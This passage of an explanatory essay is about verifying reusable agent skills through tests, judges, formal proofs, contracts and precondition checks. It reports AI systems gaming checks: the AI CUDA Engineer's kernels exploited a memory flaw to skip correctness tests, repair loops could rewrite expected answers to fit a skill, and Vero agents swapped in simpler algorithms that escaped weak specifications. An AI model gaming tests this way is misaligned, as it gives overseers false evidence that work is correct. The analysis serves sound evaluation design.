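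Of 7,937 attempts that WebArena's scoring program had accepted, Hippo's judge flagged 412 (about 5%) as successes for the wrong reason. In 345 of those, the agent had given no answer. Many of these were tasks where the correct answer was "N/A", and the scoring program had accepted an empty reply as a match. Human reviewers checked a sample of 94 flagged cases and confirmed 86.

Replacing the judge with plain success and failure labels lowered Hippo's results by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. The loss was largest on the map site, which also had the most flagged attempts. But the judge had also explained why attempts failed, so part of the loss may come from the missing explanations.

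### The AI CUDA Engineer

In the Hippo case, a bad lesson passed by accident. A system that generates many candidates and keeps the best-scoring ones can also select candidates that pass a test without doing the work. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. The system repeatedly rewrote each kernel to make it faster. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times and published an archive of about 30,000 kernels.

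Others who tested the kernels could not reproduce the speed-ups. According to Sakana's correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the system had found a flaw in how the test code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A fuller copy of the statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* credits a reader with finding the problem. Sakana apologised, strengthened its tests and promised to revise the paper.

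In *KernelBench v0.1*, the Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains a benchmark for such kernels, describes how this kind of flaw can work. The test first runs a correct program, which leaves its answer in memory. It then runs the new kernel and reads the answer from the same place, so a kernel that does nothing appears to be correct.

It is also extremely fast. If a system keeps the fastest kernel that passes, it will choose one that skips the work over one that does it. Even if the test wrongly accepts only one kernel in a hundred, most of the top-ranked kernels in the archive could then be fakes. The earlier calculation for judges assumed that nobody had selected candidates for their ability to pass, so it would be far too optimistic here.

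In Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. Excluding tasks with known loopholes, the average was 1.49 times. KernelBench had also tested each kernel with only one configuration of inputs, so a kernel that worked only for that configuration could pass. The paper's replacement benchmark varies the inputs and starting values.

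Lange and colleagues use three model judges to screen kernels before testing. The judges look for compilation, memory and numerical errors, and were 82%, 80% and 73% accurate on sets of 30 kernels, about half of them faulty. The system uses their votes to choose four of every eight candidates to run on a real chip, which takes much longer than judging them. A kernel that the judges accept must still pass the tests before it is admitted.

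Tests on random inputs can miss errors even in kernels that don't exploit the test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a KernelBench kernel in which some parts of the calculation could read results before other parts had finished writing them. This error produces a wrong answer only with certain timing, and the kernel passed. The researchers had a model look for possible flaws in a sample of kernels and write a test for each flaw, and they checked the tests by hand. They concluded that random inputs had overstated the rate of correct kernels by 31%.

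The archive is still in use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with Sakana's on 59 problems. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to review the fastest kernel labeled "correct" for each problem, reject it if it gamed the test, and move on to the next fastest. Anyone else who wants to rely on the archive has to do similar work, because the labels came from the flawed test.

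*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a newer archive with stricter conditions. A kernel can join only if it passes the benchmark's correctness test on every workload. If it becomes the best so far, the system also checks its robustness. Of the new best kernels that went through this check, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed outright, even though they had all passed the correctness test. Before submitting a kernel, the system repeats the robustness check with 16 sets of random values on the exact file it will send, so that a pass on an earlier version doesn't count for an edited one. Kernels that never become the best don't get the robustness check during the run, so there is weaker evidence that they are correct.

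### Tests from the procedure's own author

A model that writes a procedure can also write tests for it with almost no extra work. These tests can catch slips such as a misspelt name or a missing input, but they are much less likely to catch a misunderstanding. If the model wrongly applies a rule that refunds on mixed payments go to the gift card, it will write a program that sends all $60 there and a test that checks for that result. If it doesn't account for partial returns, both the program and its tests will omit them.

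*MIND-Skill* (2026) gives the finished skill to a second agent, which has to reconstruct the original trace from it, so the check doesn't rely only on the author's tests. The system also checks whether the reconstructed steps work and grades the skill's documentation. A poor reconstruction can reveal a missing step. But if the skill includes an incidental detail of the original run, such as paying the gift card first, the reconstruction will match the trace more closely. The skills also improved results on tasks that weren't used to write them, which is stronger evidence than the reconstruction.

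SkillFoundry tests its skills in stages. Every candidate skill has to run as described, handle simulated data, and give the same output each time for the same input. Skills for computing clusters also need a test with the cluster's software. A further stage compares an agent's work with and without the skill, which can reveal that a skill runs perfectly but is too incomplete to help.

When a skill fails to run, a repair loop diagnoses the problem, changes the skill or the test, and tries again. Changing the test is sometimes right, because tests can be wrong, but it also lets a bad skill pass if the system changes the expected answer to match the skill's output. SkillFoundry removes any skill it can't repair, so all 286 skills in the library had passed by definition, and their passing is weak evidence of quality. Shen and colleagues describe the internal tests as a screening step, not as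 proof that a skill is useful.

Their outside evaluations are more convincing because other people decided what the right result was. Experts in statistical genetics graded the scDRS analyses without knowing which ones had used the skill. With the skill, two of three runs matched the experts' own numbers exactly, and the average error fell from 0.11 to 0.02.

The finance team's test orders are independent in the same sense, as long as the model that writes the program never sees the answers. Hippo's "N/A" lesson is an example of what can happen when it does. An independent tester can still overlook partial returns, but is less likely to do so for the same reason as the model.

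### Counting what a procedure breaks

An agent's success rate can rise even when a new procedure breaks tasks the agent used to get right. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 50 refunds right without the procedure and 36 right with it. The procedure may have fixed six failures and broken nothing, or it may have fixed 16 and broken ten refunds that used to work.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGen*, therefore run the agent on the same tasks with and without each new skill. They call a failure that becomes a success a repair and a success that becomes a failure a regression, and calculate

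$$\text{net gain} = \text{repairs} - \text{regressions}$$

A model uses both lists to revise the skill, and the system keeps the version with the highest net gain. That gain must be at least one task and must also reach a set number of tasks and a set share of the test set. If no version qualifies, the agent works without a skill. In the refund example, both skills have a net gain of six, so they would rank equally under this rule, but the list of ten broken refunds would be available for the next revision.

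Later revisions were often worse. By the eighth round, keeping the latest version would have lowered the agents' accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while keeping the best version so far would have raised it by 8.1.

The 8.1 points are too optimistic, because Ma and colleagues measured them on the same tasks they used to choose the best version. Suppose a skill is useless, but ten of 50 tasks still change outcome at random because the agent acts differently from run to run. On average, the repairs and regressions cancel out. But the highest-scoring of eight such versions will typically show a net gain of four or five tasks, or about nine points, by luck alone.

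Ma and colleagues dealt with this by retesting the chosen skills on new tasks. Across 80 combinations of model and task set, accuracy rose in 50, stayed the same in 25 and fell in five. Each of the eight models gained between 3.3 and 10.1 points on average. In some of the 25 unchanged cases, accuracy presumably stayed the same because the system had rejected the skill.

The new tasks came from the same benchmarks as the old ones, and some accepted skills still applied their advice too broadly. Only a proof could rule out an error on every input. The net gain also gives every task the same weight. A refund program that fixed ten small delays but once paid a customer $4,000 instead of $40 would have a net gain of nine.

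## Checking a procedure by proof

Tests leave premise 2 in doubt because they cover only some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. A person or a model then writes a mathematical argument that the program always meets the specification, and another program, the proof checker, confirms every step. The shop would no longer have to wonder whether the program handles an order unlike the 40 it tried, but it would still have to get the specification right.

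### A specification for sorting

Suppose a developer wants a verified tool that sorts a list of refunds by amount. The specification has two parts. The precondition is what must be true before the program runs, here that the input is a list of numbers. The postcondition is what must be true afterwards. An obvious first attempt is that the output is in order:

$$\text{out}[i] \le \text{out}[j] \quad \text{whenever } i < j$$

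A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The proof is trivial, and a checker will accept it. The developer could add that the output must contain every number in the input and no others. That rules out the empty list, but given 20, 40, 20, the program could still return 20, 40, which loses a refund. The postcondition has to require each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input.

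A bad precondition can cause a similar problem. If it restricts the input to lists with one item, a program that returns its input unchanged can be proved correct even though it is useless.

Given the right specification, a proof can show that a program is correct for every input. For example, a program can sort a list of numbers by setting the first number aside, sorting the rest in the same way, and inserting the first number where it belongs. An empty list is already sorted. If the program correctly sorts every list of *n* numbers, it also correctly sorts every list of *n* + 1, because inserting a number in the right place keeps the list in order and adds only that number. The program is therefore correct for lists of any length. This argument relies on a smaller result about insertion, called a lemma, which other proofs can use once someone has proved it.

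Dafny and Verus, two languages for writing verified programs, turn a program and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. The programmer adds hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, which mathematicians also use, the user builds the proof in steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks it.

### Programs that carry their proofs

Checking a proof is usually quick, even though finding one can be very hard. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula used this difference in a scheme called proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program includes a proof that it obeys a safety policy, such as never accessing other programs' memory. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, because a program that breaks the policy has no valid proof.

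*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* applies this idea to skills. Each skill comes with the results of three analyses and a signed statement that ties those results to that version of the skill. When the harness starts, it repeats the analyses and compares the results. The supplier's files are only a saved copy of the results, so a false result in them should not get a skill accepted.

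### What a proof can cover in a skill

`split_refund` is ordinary code, so someone could prove its full behaviour, namely that it returns to each card exactly what the customer paid with that card. The written instructions around it can't be proved this way. Metere points out that a model's response depends on its weights, the prompt and chance, so analysing a skill's text can't establish what the model will do with it. Badhe and colleagues accordingly rate skills as only partly verifiable before use. They rate tools as verifiable, but only in the sense that software can check the format of a call.

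The harness can still limit what the model does, because every action passes through it. In Metere's scheme, each skill lists its permissions, such as reading files in one folder or making payments. To reach the highest level, FORMAL, a skill needs three results:

1. An analyser reads each script without running it and works out every kind of effect it could have. All of them must be on the list. If a script can create new code and run it, the analyser has to assume that it could do anything.
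2. A type checker, which checks how a program's parts fit together, confirms that the harness can't carry out an action that isn't on the list.
3. A solver looks for any sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that would change the outside world without an approved entry in the log. It must find none.

Metere gives the example of a skill that downloads web pages and summarises them. The first analysis shows that its script also saves the pages in a folder, which the list of permissions doesn't mention. The operator has to add the permission or change the script.

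FORMAL therefore means that a skill stays within its permissions, not that it does the task correctly. If a refund skill were permitted to make payments of up to $100 each, the proof could rule out a refund of $4,000, but not one to the wrong card. It also wouldn't stop the model from telling one customer another's address, since an ordinary message uses no permission. Metere lists such leaks among the gaps.

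The level also determines when a person has to approve an action that the software can't undo:

| Level | Evidence | When a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| UNVERIFIED | None | Every time |
| DECLARED | An authorised signer has read the skill and vouches for its list of permissions | Only for actions that aren't on the list |
| TESTED | The skill has also passed a trial under attack | As for DECLARED, but the harness ends the session if the effects don't match the log |
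| FORMAL | A machine-checkable proof shows that the skill keeps to its list | As for TESTED |

A proof therefore doesn't reduce the number of approvals. It only gives a better reason to trust the list. (Metere is inconsistent about unlisted actions: in one passage the harness refuses them outright, and in another a person can approve them.)

Metere's released software falls short of the theory. The theory requires an analyser that never misses an effect, but the default one searches scripts for known text patterns, so it could miss a payment made through an unfamiliar library. For the third result, the software tries every possible sequence of actions. With ten permissions and eight actions, that is about 200 million sequences, which a computer can check. But Metere gives 100 actions as a typical length, and even with three permissions there would be more than 10^60 sequences. Users can replace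 both the analyser and the search with stronger tools.

### Contracts that software checks during a run

Preconditions and postconditions are useful even without a proof, because software can check them while the agent works. Programmers call these conditions together a contract. *ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to web tasks. A model drafts a skill, and the system rewrites it with a goal, preconditions, steps, postconditions, recovery rules and stopping checks. Each step specifies a page element, an action, an input, and what should be true afterwards. For example, after the agent types a search word, ordinary code confirms that the search box contains it, so no model has to judge the result.

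When a check fails, the system reports which step failed and the type of error, such as a missing page element. A model then changes only that part of the skill. In one task, the original skill led the agent to a promising post about the moon but stopped there. The repair added the missing click and answer.

On 20 simple tasks from the MiniWoB benchmark, agents with these repaired skills succeeded 77.5% of the time with the model GLM-4.6V and 81.0% with Qwen3.5-Plus. With the models' own unchecked skills, the rates were 66.5% and 60.5%. When the models could freely rewrite a failed skill, the rates were 62.0% and 60.5%, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain.

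VisualWebArena, which has more realistic websites, gave a similar pattern:

| Model | No skill | Unchecked skill | Contract skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 12.5% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 28.1% | 10.9% | 37.5% |

These percentages don't fit the 300 attempts that Lu and colleagues describe, since 12.5% of 300 is 37.5. All six would fit 64 attempts, so the sample may be much smaller than stated.

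A contract check applies to only one run, and like a proof, it can catch only the errors its conditions cover. Its advantage over a proof is that it tests the real page instead of a description of it.

Some conditions are also hard to write in a form that software can check. *Skill-V* (2026) therefore lets an agent use a skill that has only a written description, before anyone has turned that description into required steps, forbidden actions and other checks.

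### How well models write verified code

Proofs about programs used to take so much expert work that few developers attempted them. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do the work. They gave nine models formal specifications and asked for both the program and the proof. The models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each one.

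| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

The three languages had different mixes of tasks, so the table doesn't show exactly how much harder Lean is. *AlgoVeri* removes this problem by specifying the same 77 classical algorithms in all three. Its tasks also seem harder, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 40.3% of them in Dafny.

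The results from 2025 are already badly out of date. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 proved every lemma it attempted in Coq, another proof system, including all 318 in the reglang collection. Earlier language-model provers had proved about one in eight of those. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of a set of 100 Lean tasks taken from real verification projects. These tasks were the easier part of verification, because the program and its specification already existed and the model only had to supply the proof.

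Results also depend heavily on the setup. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 67 in another harness, OpenCode. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the vericoding tasks in Lean with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the best model, GPT-5.4, solved 24.6%.

Whole programs are harder to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) converted 43 real software projects to Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. Agents had 90 minutes to write each project's code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. GPT-5.5 proved that its code met 87.3% of the individual specifications, but the code could still contain the bugs that the remaining specifications were meant to exclude.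 Newer models may do better.

Models working with proof assistants now produce machine-checked proofs in both mathematics and programming, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) notes that such proofs are easy to check. For a program as small as `split_refund`, producing the proof may soon take less effort than deciding what to prove.

### Who writes the specification

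In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured the value of a good specification. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and varied what else the model received. The two rows of the table that involve proof show averages over three verification systems.

| What the agent receives | Bugs fixed, according to the tests |
|---|---|
| The bug report | 85.0% |
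| The report and a proof tool, with instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The report and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| The report, a proof tool and a correct specification, which also reveals the location | 95.1% |

A specification that the agent wrote itself didn't help, while a correct one raised the success rate by about ten points. The location explains about three of those points. Requiring the agent to also prove its fix correct by its own specification hardly changed the success rate, so the proof wasn't the obstacle.

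In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues had the model write only specifications, each with a program that met it. Model judges accepted 56% of the specifications. Most of the rejected ones were right about the functions they covered but left out part of what the bug report required. A specification for `split_refund` might similarly define the amount to refund to each card but not require the program to mark the order as refunded. A program could meet that specification and still issue a second refund when the customer writes again.

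Formal specifications caught errors that tests missed. Without a specification, the agent produced 425 fixes that passed all the tests, but a model that searched for further test cases found that 134 of them (32%) behaved differently from the official fix. (The paper gives 26.8%, a share of all 500 tasks.) Some of those differences may not matter to users. Writing the specification in structured English instead of logic raised the share of fixes that passed the tests to 97.8%, but only 80.0% passed with the further search. With formal specifications, nearly every fix that passed the tests also had a valid proof.

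Proof checkers can't detect that a specification is too weak. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of their models' successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations from another language. Software can catch cruder shortcuts, such as a command that makes the checker skip a step, because they are visible in the file.

One specification in *Vero* requires that when a banking program creates a new account, the account's balance is zero. A program that also deleted everyone else's account would meet this condition, so a function like this needs several specifications. In five cases, agents replaced a project's algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify but less efficient. The replacements met every specification because none covered speed.

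A specification can also be impossible to meet, and proof does help detect this. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that no program could meet a given specification, or that a reference program was wrong. These proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

### Lemma libraries

A proved lemma is probably the clearest case of a procedure verified before reuse. Its conditions are explicit, and the proof checker confirms at every use that they hold. If someone applies a lemma about inserting into a sorted list to an unsorted one, the checker rejects the new proof, so choosing the wrong lemma wastes time but can't lead to a false theorem.

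LEGO-Prover (2023) had a language model build a library of lemmas while it worked through competition problems. The system stored each lemma that passed the proof checker and searched the library when it started a new problem. It solved more problems than its predecessors, but reusing lemmas does not seem to explain the improvement. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found in 2024 that the system hardly ever reused a lemma. In a 2025 follow-up, they found no direct reuse at all, and the system's advantage over simply prompting the model disappeared once they accounted for the extra computation.

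In *Vero*, by contrast, agents reused lemmas constantly. In 80 of the 82 runs that completed a project, at least one lemma supported the proofs of two or more specifications, and such helper results typically made up over 70% of the proof text. The agents wrote these lemmas for the project in front of them, where many specifications concern the same data. Competition problems have much less in common. A library of perfectly correct lemmas can therefore still fail premise 1, if later problems don't call for them. (The count covers only completed projects, so it doesn't show that sharing lemmas caused the success.)

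### What a proof takes for granted

If the specification is right, a proof shows that `split_refund` will send the right instructions to the payment service for every order that meets the precondition, including orders that no test has tried. Whether the customer gets the right amount also depends on what the service does with those instructions.

Even a proof about ordinary software usually includes assumptions of this kind. One bug in *SWE-Proof* made a plotting library cut off part of some charts. The specification requires the plot's boundary to contain every point and to touch a point on each side. Without the second condition, an enormous boundary would satisfy the specification. The corrected code gets its points from another function in the library, which Ma and colleagues didn't verify. They assumed that, in one mode, it returns every point in order, and they tested this assumption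 with random and hand-picked inputs.

The Lean proof is also about a version of the fix written in Lean, while the library is in Python. The researchers therefore ran a Python copy of the verified version alongside the real code on at least 100,000 inputs and looked for differences. The guarantee for the real library depends on tests in two places, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a proof.

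The shop has less information to work with because it can't read the payment service's code. A proof of `split_refund` might assume that each instruction moves the money exactly once and that an error message means no money has moved. Suppose the service sometimes makes the payment and then reports an error because its reply arrived too late. The program tries again, and the customer gets $40 twice. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about error messages is false.

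The proof doesn't cover the decision to call the program either. Suppose the program's precondition is that the customer is returning the whole order. If the agent calls it when the customer is returning only one of the two lamps they ordered, the proof guarantees nothing about the result. Lean would reject a lemma used this way, but a payment program will run unless the harness checks the precondition first. Often the only evidence for the precondition is the customer's message, which the model has to interpret.

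## Using a correct procedure on the wrong task

Premise 3 requires the new task to be of the kind the check covered. Suppose the online shop starts selling abroad. A customer in Canada orders the $60 lamp and pays $12 import duty at checkout, which the shop passes on to the customs office. She pays $20 of the $72 with a gift card and $52 with a bank card, then returns the lamp. The agent calls `split_refund`, which returns $20 to the gift card and $52 to the bank card. But the shop's policy for foreign orders is to refund only the $60, because customers can claim the duty back from the customs office. She could also claim it and so get the $12 twice.

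The program followed its specification, which requires it to return to each card the amount the customer paid with it. A proof that the program meets the specification would cover this order too. The order also falls within the recorded range of the check, "full refunds on orders with at most one bank card and one gift card". All 40 of the finance team's test orders were domestic, but nobody wrote that down because the shop had only domestic orders at the time.

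A faulty procedure gives wrong results on the tasks it was written for, so someone has to correct it. `split_refund` works correctly for domestic orders and only needs a limit on when the agent may call it. A developer who mistook its wrong refunds on other orders for a bug might change the program to refund only the price of the goods, and domestic customers would stop getting their delivery charges back.

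In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each kind of failure happens. They collected 355 runs in which an agent with stored lessons or workflows failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without them. A language model compared the runs and traced 184 of the failures to a stored item. In 70 of these, the item itself was wrong. In 41, the agent applied a valid item outside its scope, and in 45 it misused a valid item in some other way. In the remaining 28, it overlooked a better item. Valid items therefore caused more failures than wrong ones, although the model relied on the agent's written reasoning, which may not give the real cause.

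### Why a close match is weak evidence

Agents usually find a procedure by comparing its description with the request. The Canadian customer writes, "I'd like to return my lamp. I paid partly with a gift card." That closely matches the description of `split_refund`, but the customs charge appears only in the order record. A close match is evidence for a precondition only if close matches are less likely when the precondition is false. Customers abroad ask for refunds in the same words as customers at home, so if 5% of orders carry a customs charge, about 5% of the closely matching requests will be for orders that carry one.

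*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) separates retrieval, which finds candidate skills, from selection, which must check that a candidate's preconditions hold in the current situation and that using it is worth the resources it takes.

A record of past successes also doesn't show how much a procedure helped, because the agent might have succeeded without it. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 240 questions in logic and medical calculation, once with a relevant skill and once without it. With the skill, the model answered 227 questions (94.6%) correctly, but it also answered 204 of those correctly without the skill. The skill corrected 23 wrong answers and made seven right answers wrong. Zep's trust values and MACLA's success counts don't capture this difference, because they record only what happened when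 the agent used the procedure.

Guo and colleagues' system, SkillApt, uses such pairs to decide when to load a skill. For a new question, it looks up at most five similar past questions for that skill and loads the skill only if it did more good than harm on them, giving closer matches more weight. On 160 new questions, SkillApt loaded a skill 26.3% of the time, and the model answered 91.3% correctly. When a language model made the decision instead, it loaded one 98.8% of the time, with the same success rate. SkillApt also relies on similar wording, but it compares the new question with past questions whose outcomes are known, rather than with a description. The shop couldn't collect such pairs from real refunds because it can pay each customer only once, so it would need a simulated payment service.

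### The water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people kept using a practised method on problems it didn't suit. They had to work out how to measure a certain amount of water using three jars of known sizes. The problems in the table come from *Mind the Trap*, a later study that adapted Luchins's task.

| Type of problem | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Goal | Result of B − A − 2C | Simple solution |
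|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 31 | 61 | 12 | 6 | 6 | None |
| Both methods work | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| The practised method fails | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 | A − C |

*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) describes Luchins's basic procedure. People practised a long method on six problems, then solved two where a simple method also worked, one where the long method failed, and two more where both worked. In one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two problems after practice used the long method. People who had not practised it tended to use the simple one.

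Sticking with the long method was often reasonable because, as Shulman points out, a practised person can apply it in a few seconds, and looking for a shortcut might take longer. The refund agent calls a stored program for much the same reason. The habit does real harm only when the practised method gives a wrong answer.

In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested how this depends on the amount of practice. They divided 81 students into six groups and gave each group a different number of practice problems.

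| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who solved the problem where the practised method fails | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |

Luchins had claimed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference, but had published no systematic evidence for this. Each group had only about 14 students, so the small differences on the left of the table are probably due to chance, but the drop on the right is large.

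Meeting a problem where the method failed made people more flexible. Before that problem, 24 of the 81 students used the simple solution on both problems that allowed it, and afterwards 44 did. A warning also helped. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), more than half of Luchins's practised subjects found the simple solution after he told them, "Don't be blind."

Someone who measures out 9 units instead of 6 can tell that the method failed, but after the Canadian refund, the agent learns only that the payment service accepted both payments.

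### Conditions for the rest of the plan

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes two programs for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS made the plans, and PLANEX supervised their execution, checking whether a stored plan still applied while the robot carried it out. A plan to fetch a box from the next room, for example, had the robot go through the door and push the box back through it. STRIPS had a description of each action that listed its precondition, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false.

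STRIPS could save a successful plan as a macro, a general version that a later plan could use as a single action. It first replaced the names of particular rooms, doors and boxes with parameters. It then repeated the proof that each action's precondition would hold, and kept only the links between parameters that the proof required. For example, the room the robot enters must be the room with the box in it, but the box can end up in a different room from the one where the robot started, because no precondition requires those two rooms to be the same.

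Replacing names with parameters can also make a plan too general. One plan pushed two boxes to two different places. In the general version, both box parameters could stand for the same box, so STRIPS would have derived that one box could be in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues fixed this by making the macro keep the first box's position as a result only if the two boxes were different.

STRIPS stored each macro in a triangle table. Its rows and columns correspond to the steps of the plan, and it shows which facts each step needs and which earlier step, if any, supplies them. PLANEX could therefore read off what had to be true for the rest of the plan to work from any point. For fetching a box, these conditions are roughly:

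| Steps left | What must be true now |
|---|---|
| Enter the box's room, then push the box | The robot is in a room with a door to the box's room, and another door or the same one leads from the box's room to the target room |
| Push the box | The robot is in the box's room, which has a door to the target room |
| None | The box is in the target room |

The robot must be in the box's room to push the box, but the first row doesn't require this because the first step will take the robot there.

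PLANEX checked these conditions before every action, from the last row up, and acted on the first row whose conditions were true. If the box was already in the target room, the robot stopped. If a push failed, the robot tried again. If the robot found a door locked, PLANEX could fill in the parameters differently and send it through another room. If no row's conditions were true, STRIPS made a new plan.

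The same idea would help with refunds. Suppose the connection fails after `split_refund` has returned $20 to the gift card for a domestic order but before it has returned $40 to the bank card. Running the program again could send the $20 twice. With a triangle table, the harness would find that only the conditions for the second payment were true and resume there.

Planning researchers still use parts of this work. In a blog post that borrows the paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, dillonzchen reports that two of the paper's ideas helped produce better results than the best existing methods for learning to plan. These ideas were replacing particular objects with parameters and working backwards from a goal to the conditions it requires.

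A triangle table can include only conditions that someone wrote into the description of the actions. If the description of a refund payment doesn't mention import duty, every condition in the table will be true for the Canadian order. Fikes and colleagues had to describe only a few rooms, doors and boxes. A shop has far more kinds of orders, and more kinds appear whenever the shop changes what it sells or where.

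### "When to use" fields

Most skills today have a sentence or two about when to use them, which the model interprets. These written conditions can cover things that are hard to express in logic, such as whether a customer wants a refund or an exchange. But a written condition doesn't make the model look up the relevant facts, and the Agent Skills format doesn't require the harness to recheck the condition before later steps.

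The instructions for choosing a skill also use different criteria. *Skill-V* has a model decide whether a skill could be useful at some point during the task, even if its preconditions don't hold yet. This makes sense because an earlier step may make them true, which is also why the first row of the box table leaves out the robot's later position. But a precondition may still be unmet when the agent reaches the skill, so the system needs to check the preconditions before using it.

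*EvolvingBrain* (2026) gives the model stricter instructions. The model must not select part of a stored plan merely because that part shares a broad topic or an object name with the request. For individual actions, the model must judge from the current state whether the skill applies, and if memory conflicts with what the agent observes, the observation takes priority.

*SkillAligner* (2026) compares each skill's preconditions with the available tools, action formats, resources and permissions. It marks a skill "direct" if the agent can use it as it is or after a safe repair. It discards a skill if a core assumption conflicts with the environment and can't be repaired without changing the task. If a condition can be checked only during the task, it marks the skill "guarded" and gives it to the agent as conditional advice to test against later observations. This comes closest to what PLANEX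 did, except that a model must judge whether the condition holds.

The shop could make `split_refund` a guarded skill with the condition that the order has no customs charge. But someone would first have to think of customs charges, and people are most likely to do that just after dealing with one.

### Successful memories that mislead

Ding and colleagues warn that an agent can replay a skill based on one success in a situation it no longer fits. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, measured how much damage this can do. They tested the 14-billion-weight and 72-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld. For each task, the agent received up to ten traces of similar tasks, drawn from the 252 successful traces that came with *Memp*, the system whose full traces had worked better than summaries in earlier experiments.

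| What the agent received | Success, 14B model | Success, 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved traces | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full traces, unchanged | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Unchanged traces, cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full traces with corrected actions | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Shortened traces with corrected actions (MATE) | 81.3% | 93.3% |

The traces accurately recorded successful attempts, but some actions were in an older format that the simulated home no longer accepted. It was as if a trace told the agent to "put" a cup on a shelf when the program now accepted only "move". Correcting 19 of 877 lines raised the smaller model's success rate from 20.1% to 82.1%. Shortening the traces without correcting them hardly helped the smaller model, so their length wasn't its main problem.

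The researchers' system, MATE, makes these corrections after the search and before the agent sees the traces. It removes old instructions, extracts each action with the observations before and after it, and rewrites any action that exactly matches a rule in a fixed list. It then shortens the result to fit a token limit. None of these steps uses a language model. A bare list of the corrected actions, only 290 tokens long, worked about as well, so there is no good evidence that the surrounding observations helped.

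MATE helps only when the traces contain something to correct. When the smaller model used new traces in the current format, it succeeded 79.9% of the time with full traces and 76.9% with MATE. On the trip-planning benchmark TravelPlanner, the share of successful plans was up to 4.9 points higher with full traces than with MATE, perhaps because a trip plan has to meet constraints that span many steps. MATE also can't correct an action that isn't on its list. Someone who knows both formats can easily write a rule that replaces "put" with "move", but rewording the domestic refund method would not make it right for the Canadian order.

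### Following a lesson back to its evidence

An agent might notice that a lesson doesn't fit its task if it could see where the lesson came from. Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace, a memory system that keeps three linked records of each past run: up to three short lessons, a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and the complete trace. The agent receives all the lessons at the start of a new task. It should follow a lesson's links if the lesson lacks a needed detail, conflicts with another lesson, or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

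In one Minecraft crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the record of the successful run, saw that the method had worked, and completed the task. Another agent with the same lessons but no access to the past runs followed the wrong lesson and failed.

Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks from five benchmarks. They measured how often the agent succeeded on tasks that, without memory, it usually failed (gain) and how often it failed on tasks that it usually solved (regression). Gain was 8 percentage points higher with WikiTrace than with the lessons alone.

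| | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (in a repeat test) |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

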